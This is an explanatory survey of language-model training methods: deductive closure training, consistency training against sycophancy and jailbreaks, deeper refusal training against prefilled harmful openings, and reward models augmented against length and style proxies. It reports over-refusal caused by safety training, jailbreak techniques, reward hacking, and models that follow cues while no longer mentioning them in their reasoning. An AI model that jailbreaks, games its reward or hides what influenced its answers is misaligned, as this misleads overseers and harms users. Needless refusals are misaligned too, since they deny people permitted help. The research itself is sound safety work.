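A language model can often work out the consequences of a statement in its prompt, even when training on that statement would not teach it those consequences. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to produce training data. The model is prompted to write statements that a seed statement implies or contradicts, and to estimate the probability that each statement is true. A program then chooses the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent, and the model is trained on the results.

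Suppose the model gives the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.6, the implication "The banjo music of early country came from Britain" 0.2, and the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States" 0.9. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the score is $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.012$. If the seed is false, the other two can have any labels, and the best score comes from labeling the implication false and the contradiction true, which gives $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.288$. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

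Consistency constrains the labels in the training data, because the program rejects every set of labels that violates it. But a model trained on those labels can still contradict itself.

The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B, using fewer than 600 statements that the model wrote itself. Its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that makes the labels consistent, it reached 77.5%. Training only on the seed statements gave 80.0%, and results varied enough between runs that the benefit of adding implications and contradictions is uncertain.

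They also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The share of pairs in which the model labeled both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. The reported accuracies imply that the share labeled both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, so the share given the same label fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. Labeling both Zendaya claims false isn't a logical contradiction, since a person could have been raised somewhere else. But the rise in such pairs suggests that the model partly learned to call fewer claims true, which is easier than learning to tell the two claims apart.

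The method also partly overcomes the reversal curse, because a model asked for the implications of "A's mother is B" may write that B's child is A. Akyürek and colleagues found that accuracy on reversed parent and child questions rose from 2.2% to 48.3% after the model was trained on these implications. On facts that link a name to a description, it rose only from about 3% to between 11% and 16%. As with reversed text, the training data had to include the missing direction. The advantage is that the model generated it from a general request for implications, so no one had to write a rule for reversal.

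If the seeds are false, the same process teaches the model their false implications. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model invented changes to real facts, then asked questions that required combining a changed fact with other information. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the false facts. After ten changes, ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts gave an accuracy of 0.7%, while training on their implications as well gave up to 41.7%. With 1,000 changes, the accuracies were 4.1% and 15.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use such training to make a model better at generating logically consistent misinformation.

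## Adding irrelevant cues to prompts: training against sycophancy and unsafe compliance

A probe trained only for consistency can track a user's opinion instead of the truth. Similarly, chatbots often change their answers to match what the user seems to believe. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) call this sycophancy in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines human preference data, automated judges and stored information about the user as possible sources.

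Unsafe compliance can have a similar cause. A model may refuse a harmful request when someone asks directly, then comply when the same request comes inside a role-play or a long list of harmless requests. Prompts designed to get around refusals this way are called jailbreaks.

For both sycophancy and unsafe compliance, the model already responds well to the prompt without the added cues. Consistency training uses that response as the label for the same prompt with the cues added, so nobody has to write a correct answer. This can reduce both failures a lot, but the best evidence so far suggests that models learn to give the added text less weight without learning when it is relevant.

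### Training on the model's own answers

Chua and colleagues' method, called output training below, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no cue and record its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

If $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde x$ the altered one and $y$ the recorded answer, the loss is

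$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the model's original parameters and $\theta$ the ones that training adjusts. The original model supplies the target, so training pulls the altered prompt's answer towards the clean one and not the other way round.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, this way on 10,000 prompts containing the cue. They added as many ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, which was sometimes correct. If it had always pointed to a wrong one, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. The researchers also worded the cue in 64 slightly different ways and varied its place in the prompt.

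Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its behavior even without cues in the prompts, so a control model was trained on clean prompts paired with the same kind of answers.

### Transfer to other cues and tasks

The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The training data included only the first cue and none of the tasks used for testing.

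| Cue | Before | Control | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

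The effect on untrained cues is uneven, and the control accounts for about a third of it. Relative to the original model, the rate for untrained cues fell by 37% when training used all the paraphrases of the cue, but by only 20% when it used a single wording.

Chua and colleagues suggest that the model stayed sensitive to answer order because the prompt contains no separate piece of text to ignore. Its answers also didn't become more consistent across ten paraphrases of each question. They varied slightly more after output training than before, and exactly as much as in the control. If the model had learned to respond only to the content of a question, both results should have improved. It seems to have learned something narrower, closer to discounting text that points to an answer.

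### Matching activations instead of answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared output training with training the model's internal activations to match with and without the irrelevant cues. They describe output training as a kind of recontextualization, in which a model generates answers under one prompt and trains on them under another.

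They first tested whether matching activations would help. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, processed a prompt with a sycophantic cue, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. The share of questions on which it avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%, or to 65% when they replaced activations at only one layer.

Activation training tries to build this replacement into the model. Let $h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x)$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The loss is

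$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\tilde x) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The average covers every layer but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. These tokens include the whole question if the cue comes first, but may include little more than the prompt's closing formatting if the cue comes last. Matching more positions made training unstable. The loss doesn't use the model's answers.

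The trained version recovered less than half of the gain from direct replacement, with Gemma 2 2B avoiding sycophancy on 64% of questions.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. For sycophancy, they trained on Chua and colleagues' questions and tested on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, using prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

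They also trained two baselines. For the first, they fine-tuned each model on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the second, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the altered prompt. The table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy.

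| Model | Untrained | Output | Activation | DPO | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Output and activation training worked about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini had less room to improve, and activation training made almost no difference to it. Training Gemini on the old answers lowered its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while output training left it at 89.1%. This is a good practical reason to generate fresh targets with the model itself.

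### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

For jailbreaks, the clean prompts were harmful requests, and the altered copies added role-play, misleading text or harmless requests around them. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

They measured unsafe compliance on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, on XSTest and part of WildJailbreak, because a test of harmful requests alone can't detect it. The results in this experiment are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

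| Training | Unsafe compliance, ClearHarm | Unsafe compliance, both tests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Output | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activation | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Old answers | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Output training nearly eliminated unsafe compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Activation training kept the model more helpful but prevented far fewer jailbreaks. When the two methods were combined, unsafe compliance was 6.6% and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, similar to the results of output training alone. The two harmless sets contain only 191 requests in total, so the differences in over-refusal are less certain than those in unsafe compliance.

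The choice of training pairs probably explains some of the over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, so a model could fit the data either by ignoring the framing and judging the request, or by refusing anything with an elaborate framing. Harmless requests in the same framings, with helpful answers as targets, would distinguish between the two. Irpan and colleagues left such data out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect adding it to address over-refusal. The answer rate dropped most on the WildJailbreak requests, which are harmless but written in the style of jailbreaks. Gemini answered 98.1% of them before output training and 73.1% afterwards.

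Even without those examples, over-refusal doesn't always increase so much. On Gemma 2 2B, output training cut unsafe compliance on ClearHarm from 54.4% to 2.1%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by only about 3 percentage points on each test. Irpan and colleagues also note that some other training settings for Gemini gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

### Similar answers from different activations

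The two methods had similar effects on sycophancy, so Irpan and colleagues checked whether they made the same internal changes in Gemma 3 4B. Output training increased the distance between activations for clean and altered prompts, which activation training reduces. Activation training barely reduced the output loss.

The distance between two prompts' activations can grow while their answers become more alike. Suppose a model has two activations and its answer depends only on the first. The clean prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and the altered one $(3, 1)$, about 2.2 apart. If output training moves the altered prompt's activations to $(1, 4)$, both prompts get the same answer, but their activations are 4 apart.

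The result therefore shows that a model can give invariant answers without having invariant activations, as did the classifiers trained on rotated digits. It doesn't show that the output-trained model still favors the user's opinion, because the remaining difference in activations may not affect its answers. Some of the increase may not even reflect a difference between the prompts. The activation loss measures distance from the original model's activations, so if that was the distance plotted, general drift during fine-tuning would also raise it. The output loss has a similar weakness because it depends on exact wording, so it can rise when an activation-trained model chooses the same option as before but explains it in different words.

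In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that training on outputs differs from training on internal quantities. They added two methods that match other internal quantities, including attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Training on any internal target reduced the losses for the other internal targets. Output training did not reduce these losses, and its average change to the activations was in a different direction from that of internal training.

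To learn whether the cue still has a route to the answer, researchers have to intervene on that route. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads, small components of the network, that carry a suggested letter to the answer. After each of four kinds of consistency training, they reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

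The models therefore still used the old mechanism. Where the researchers could locate the effect of activation training, it was mostly in layers before these heads, so training may have reduced the information that reached them. However, most of the remaining errors involved cues that were absent from training, so the heads' role in those errors is weaker evidence about how the models handle the trained cue.

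### Ignoring users who are right

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may generalize by ignoring too much. Chua and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when accuracy on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after output training.

Gupta and colleagues tested a more common situation, in which the user is right. They took questions that a model answered incorrectly without a cue, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time, and afterwards they followed both much less. Depending on the model and method, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

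Gupta and colleagues' training data included 239 correct suggestions, but on 144 of those questions Gemma's answer without the suggestion was different. Output training used that answer as the target, so it taught Gemma to reject the correct suggestion in those cases.

Whether a user's opinion is irrelevant is an assumption about users, much as label-preserving rotation is an assumption about images. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A user who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, suggests the second. By Bayes' rule its probability rises to 75%:

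$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.4\times0.1+0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.1+0.1\times0.1}=0.75 .$$

Consistency training penalizes the model for switching to the user's answer even when it should. The assumption that the added cue is irrelevant is more likely to hold for jailbreaks, because a role-play rarely makes a dangerous request harmless.

Gupta and colleagues tried to solve the problem by using the correct labels to drop or replace wrong targets, but this mostly weakened the effect for both wrong and correct suggestions. They point to a more promising approach from other researchers, who used reinforcement learning on suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers in either case. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

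Sycophancy and justified changes of mind may also depend on some of the same weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing weights that support sycophancy made a model less likely to revise its answer after a credible source gave it new information.

The cue's position also matters. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they tested the models with the cue at the end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and output training made Llama slightly worse than before training. Placing training cues in four different positions made output training work for cues at the end as well, but halved its effect on Llama for cues at the beginning. The training seems much more likely to have changed the models' behavior on inputs similar to the altered copies than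 to have given them a new aim of answering truthfully.

### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training has no independent standard of good behavior, so the loss does not penalize a bad answer that the model gives both with and without the cue. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become consistently unsafe, so they kept only the harmful requests that the model originally refused.

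In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training without that safeguard. They fine-tuned open models to have particular flaws, then applied several forms of consistency training. Activation training raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and output training raised it by 10.0 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant. The same methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 55.2 and 48.5 points, respectively.

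Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and suppresses fragile ones. Sycophantic responses followed a fairly fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking attempts varied widely. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the clean answers from their own flawed models, which were often sycophantic. This explanation fits output training well but is less complete for activation training, which had the larger increase but doesn't train on answers.

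Ordinary chatbots may be less at risk. In experiments by Africa and Mani, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions.

Even a desirable response can be harmful in a different context. Gautam and colleagues used output training to make Gemma 3 27B respond calmly when users repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but unsafe compliance with jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

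### Following the cue without mentioning it

When the target includes the model's reasoning, output training also penalizes any mention of the cue as a side effect, whether or not the cue affects the answer. The recorded reasoning comes from the clean prompt, which contains no user opinion, so it never mentions one.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They looked only at questions where adding a cue had switched the answer to the suggested one. After output training, the models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, including with kinds of cue absent from training. A control trained without cues didn't show this drop. Anyone reading the reasoning to see what influenced an answer would have less to go on, even though the cue had still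 apparently changed it. (Some of the switches may have been chance, since the researchers sampled one answer per prompt.)

Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option equally often with and without the cue. Let $p$ be the rate with the cue and $p_0$ the rate without it. An answer with $T=1$ if it matches the suggestion, and $T=0$ otherwise, earns the reward

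$$-(p-p_0)(T-p).$$

If the rates are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other answer earns 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue there without penalty.

For Llama, rate matching reduced cue following on cues absent from training as much as output training did. It also reduced cue following for GPT-OSS, where output training brought no clear improvement on average. The models mostly kept mentioning the cue, although GPT-OSS did so less often for the cue used in training. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for output training, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question.

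### Refusals that begin partway through an answer

These methods all alter the prompt, but in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) altered the beginning of the model's answer. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, because a model that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse. When they forced a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training to begin its answers with a short refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

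This makes the opening words a proxy for refusing harmful content. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9, the model almost never gives the harmful answer on its own. But if someone supplies the opening, the model completes the answer with probability 0.9. Ordinary safety training rarely corrects this, because the model almost never produces such openings itself and people don't write refusals that begin with harmful advice.

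Qi and colleagues created those missing examples. They paired 256 harmful requests with both a harmful answer and a refusal, and used them to further train the Llama 2 chat model, which had already been through safety training. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they started the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep its other behavior stable.

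| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement on the last two attacks matters because they differ in form from the training examples. The improvement was smallest for optimized text, presumably because optimization can find other ways to elicit a harmful answer. The model's win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test is a weak measure of over-refusal, since it doesn't focus on harmless requests that look dangerous.

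Output training can also handle supplied openings. Gautam and colleagues used it to reduce the extra compliance these openings caused to zero. The internal methods failed here because the prompt is identical in both versions and the model processes it before the answer. The prompt's activations therefore already match, leaving the methods nothing to correct.

### Effects of further training

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the effects of consistency training last by fine-tuning the trained models for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement on the trained cue. But the original model also became more likely to follow cues after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting that increase, the researchers found no clear relapse in Gemma and only weak evidence of one in Llama.

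Qi and colleagues' augmented model stayed safer than the original after harmless fine-tuning, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful answers. A separate experiment suggests that protecting the opening tokens helps against such fine-tuning. Training the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the researchers changed the loss to discourage large shifts in the first five tokens. They call this a constrained objective, but it works as a penalty. It protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses that loss. A company can require this on its own fine-tuning service, but not for a model whose weights are public.

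## Paired answers for reward models: augmenting the objective itself

Chatbot training often includes a stage in which a second model, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to score higher. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because its scores become the chatbot's training objective, augmenting the reward model's data changes that objective directly. But the chatbot can learn to exploit any proxy that remains in the scores, because training favors high-scoring answers regardless of why they score well.

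### How a reward model comes to favor long answers

A reward model gives an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ a score $r(Q,A)$. The standard Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q,A_1)-r(Q,A_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. If $\Delta$ is the lead of the answer that people chose, the training loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

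The label records which answer won but not why. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of winning answers are the longer ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by picking the longer answer. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on which answer was longer would score the longer one $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points, higher. In the 700,000 comparisons they used for training, about 60% of the winners were longer, which would produce a difference of about 0.4 points. Bold text, bullet points and stock openings can raise scores in the same way.

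A small bonus can have a large effect on the chatbot. Training typically maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales. So if a feature earns a bonus $b$ and is otherwise unrelated to the score, its odds of appearing are multiplied by $e^{b/\beta}$.

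Suppose 20% of the chatbot's answers are long at first. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.4 raises that share to 93%. A bonus of 0.1 raises it only to 40%, but if the developer then lowers $\beta$ to 0.02 to optimize harder, the share reaches 97%. Only a bonus of exactly zero is safe at every $\beta$, so the difference between a penalty and a constraint matters more here than for a classifier.

### Crome's edited pairs and ties

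*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to the human comparisons. Causal pairs differ in one quality that should matter, while neutral pairs differ only in ways that should not and are labeled as ties.

One question in their data asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five qualities that a good answer to this question needs: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then worsens the preferred answer, or improves the rejected one, in one quality at a time. To worsen accuracy, it keeps the table but replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter, and introduces some other errors. The original is labeled as the better answer of the two.

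To make a neutral pair, Crome moves two answers to an unrelated question. If the question is how to boil an egg, both versions of the global-warming table are useless, so the label is a tie. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big] = \log\big(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8},$$

where the approximation holds for small score differences. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when either answer leads by 2. It is the average of two ordinary losses, one for each answer winning, so it pulls the scores together. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would reward score differences, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.)

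After checking the edits, the researchers kept only pairs for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by more than 0.2. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original, which had roughly 60,000 comparisons.

### What each kind of pair can change

A simple reward model shows why Crome needs the ties. Let the score be $w_q$ times quality plus $w_\ell$ times length. If the answers in a causal pair differ in quality but not in length, length cancels out of $\Delta$, and the loss doesn't depend on $w_\ell$. Causal pairs can therefore increase the weight on quality, but they don't directly affect the weight on length. In text classification, by contrast, whatever the editor left unchanged appeared under both labels, so it no longer helped predict the label.

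Srivastava and colleagues prove that causal pairs alone can recover the right weights, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. But the theorem assumes a model that is fitted only to these edited pairs and uses the solution with the smallest total weight, so a feature that never varies gets no weight. It also assumes that editing a quality never changes the irrelevant features. Real training includes the original comparisons, in which longer answers still tend to win.

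Ties between answers of different lengths penalize $w_\ell$, but adding more of them only shrinks the length bonus and never removes it entirely. Each tie counts as half a win for the longer answer. If longer answers win 80% of ordinary comparisons and ties make up half the data, the longer answer's lead under a length-only model falls from 1.39 to 0.62. With 90% ties, it falls to 0.12. Ties should work better for a reward model that can also judge quality, because it relies less on length.

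A flexible reward model could also satisfy every tie on an unrelated question by giving a bonus for bullet points only if the answer fits the question. This loophole leaves the bonus in place for the answers a chatbot would actually give. Srivastava and colleagues nearly describe this rule when they write that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

Closing the loophole requires ties in which both answers are relevant and equally good. The researchers tried two sorts: paraphrases of an answer, and rewrites of the worse answer that kept its style but used the better answer's content. Adding any kind of tie improved on causal pairs alone. Ties built from unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on ordinary test pairs, while the style-preserving rewrites did best on altered pairs, roughly as expected if the loophole matters. Rewriting may leave one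 answer better than the other, which makes the tie label wrong.

### Pairing answers across questions

RRM, an earlier method from Liu and colleagues, reuses existing answers instead of editing them. For each question, they took the two original answers and added answers to other, randomly chosen questions. They labeled an answer written for the question as better than one written for another question, and labeled two answers written for other questions as a tie. This gives up to 14 new pairs per comparison, and after filtering they trained on 2.4 million pairs in total.

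When an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, the winner is about equally likely to be shorter or longer. These pairs therefore already weaken the link between length and reward, which may be why leaving out RRM's ties made little difference to the chatbots trained with it.

However, the method mainly teaches relevance, and both answers in a real comparison are usually relevant. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured relevance by how well a small model could reconstruct the question from the answer. This measure detected padding and flattery well, but was no better than chance at telling people's preferred answers from rejected ones. It could also penalize safe refusals, which may look off-topic, so they switched it off when it disagreed too strongly with the human label.

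The table shows how often Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B picked the better answer in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. The training data came from UltraFeedback. RewardBench is a standard test from other sources, and the next three columns show parts of it. reWordBench is RewardBench with altered wording and formatting.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
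|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 69.8% |

Both methods helped on data unlike the training set but not much on data like it, as expected if the reward models came to rely less on features that predict the winner only in the original data. Crome's advantage over RRM was larger in reward models that read both answers together and choose one, where Crome scored 72.7% on reWordBench and RRM scored 64.7%.

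### Equal scores for paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version of that test, with 28 alterations, such as typos, extra quotation marks and irrelevant text, that shouldn't change which answer is better. Leading reward models did much worse on the altered pairs. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%.

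They then trained a reward model on answers with numerical quality ratings and compared two ways of using paraphrases. If $a$ is the score of an answer, $b$ the score of its paraphrase and $s$ the rating, ordinary augmentation uses the loss $(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2$. As with the mirrored photo, this loss contains a penalty on the difference between the two scores, here $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. The alternative loss, $(a-s)^2+\alpha(a-b)^2$, has an explicit penalty whose weight the designer can choose. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10.

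| RewardBench category | Accuracy before alteration: standard, augmented, penalized | Accuracy after alteration: standard, augmented, penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 93.0%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 80.8%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 67.5%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 54.6%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 79.8%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 72.6%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 85.2%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 67.0%, 69.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced the drop in accuracy under alteration in every category. Part of this reduction came from lower accuracy before alteration, and on safety the penalized model was worse than the standard one both before and after. But the benefit extended to alterations very unlike paraphrases. In the hard chat category, training on paraphrases barely reduced the damage from paraphrasing (from 6.6 points to 6.4), but it halved the damage from the other alterations. The penalty seems to have made the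 scores less sensitive to surface detail in general. It probably reduces sensitivity to length less, since a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original.

Altered answers can also show which comparisons to trust less. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips formatting and filler from the preferred answer during training, and gives the comparison less weight if this changes the answer's score a lot. For a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hardest part of another benchmark rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered it to 38.5%. A comparison encourages a shortcut only if the reward model currently relies on that shortcut, so fixed weights become outdated as the model changes.

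### Dependence on the model that writes the edits

Crome doesn't require its designers to name any proxies, but it does require a language model to name the qualities that matter. The paper gives formatting and length as typical irrelevant features, yet in the global-warming example Gemini listed format and conciseness as relevant, which is reasonable for a question that asks for a table. Whether or not that list is right, it becomes part of the chatbot's objective.

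The edits can introduce proxies too. When Gemini improved the accuracy of the rejected table, it added explanations, so the more accurate answer was also longer. Crome's ties partly compensate for this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) analyzes a related problem, in which an editor fills in the most likely context for each example. A model trained on such edits may not become invariant, so the paper proposes including all the likely contexts.

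Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini as the editor with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker open model, and Crome still beat RRM. They take this as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the editor's knowledge. But in the reward models that read both answers together, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the editor seems to matter a lot. Both editors were also probably stronger than the 9-billion-parameter model they helped train. Letting that model write its own edits would help separate the method's contribution from knowledge that came from the editor.

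The list of qualities also matters in other systems. *RubricArmor* (2026) trains a model to write better scoring criteria, then uses them directly as rewards for three chatbots. Its criteria gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

An alternative is to target specific proxies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the sources of particular biases in the training data and adds counterfactual examples aimed at each bias, arguing that untargeted examples can be too uniform to help. This gives more control over known proxies but doesn't control for unknown ones.

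### Optimizing against an augmented reward model

Benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas a chatbot in training produces new ones that the reward model may misjudge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a well-known 2022 result by Gao and colleagues. As training moves a chatbot away from its starting point, the true quality of its answers rises and then falls, while the reward model's scores keep improving. *Better Call Reward* finds a similar trade-off in legal reasoning. To show that augmentation prevents this decline, an experiment has to continue training past the point where an ordinary reward model starts to fail.

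Most of the evidence comes from a milder test called best-of-$N$, in which a chatbot writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. Picking this way can make any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

The augmented reward models do well in this test. At $N=64$, the answers RRM chose had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.8% against GPT-4, compared with 40.5% for those an ordinary reward model chose, and were about 40% shorter. Wu and colleagues' penalized model won up to 59% of direct comparisons with the standard one, including after they fine-tuned a chatbot on the selected answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's choice at $N=32$ beat RRM's 45% of the time, lost 22% of the time, and tied otherwise.

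More optimization made the selected answers less safe, though Crome slowed the decline. As $N$ rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Refusals of harmless requests also became rarer, so all three reward models apparently score answering higher than refusing.

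Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with direct preference optimization, using the reward models to label the preferred answers. RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, a method that removes only the effect of length from the score, reached 48.3% and did slightly better than RRM on a conversation test. Much of RRM's benefit may therefore come from correcting for length. The training was again fairly mild, with at most two passes over a fixed set of labeled answers.

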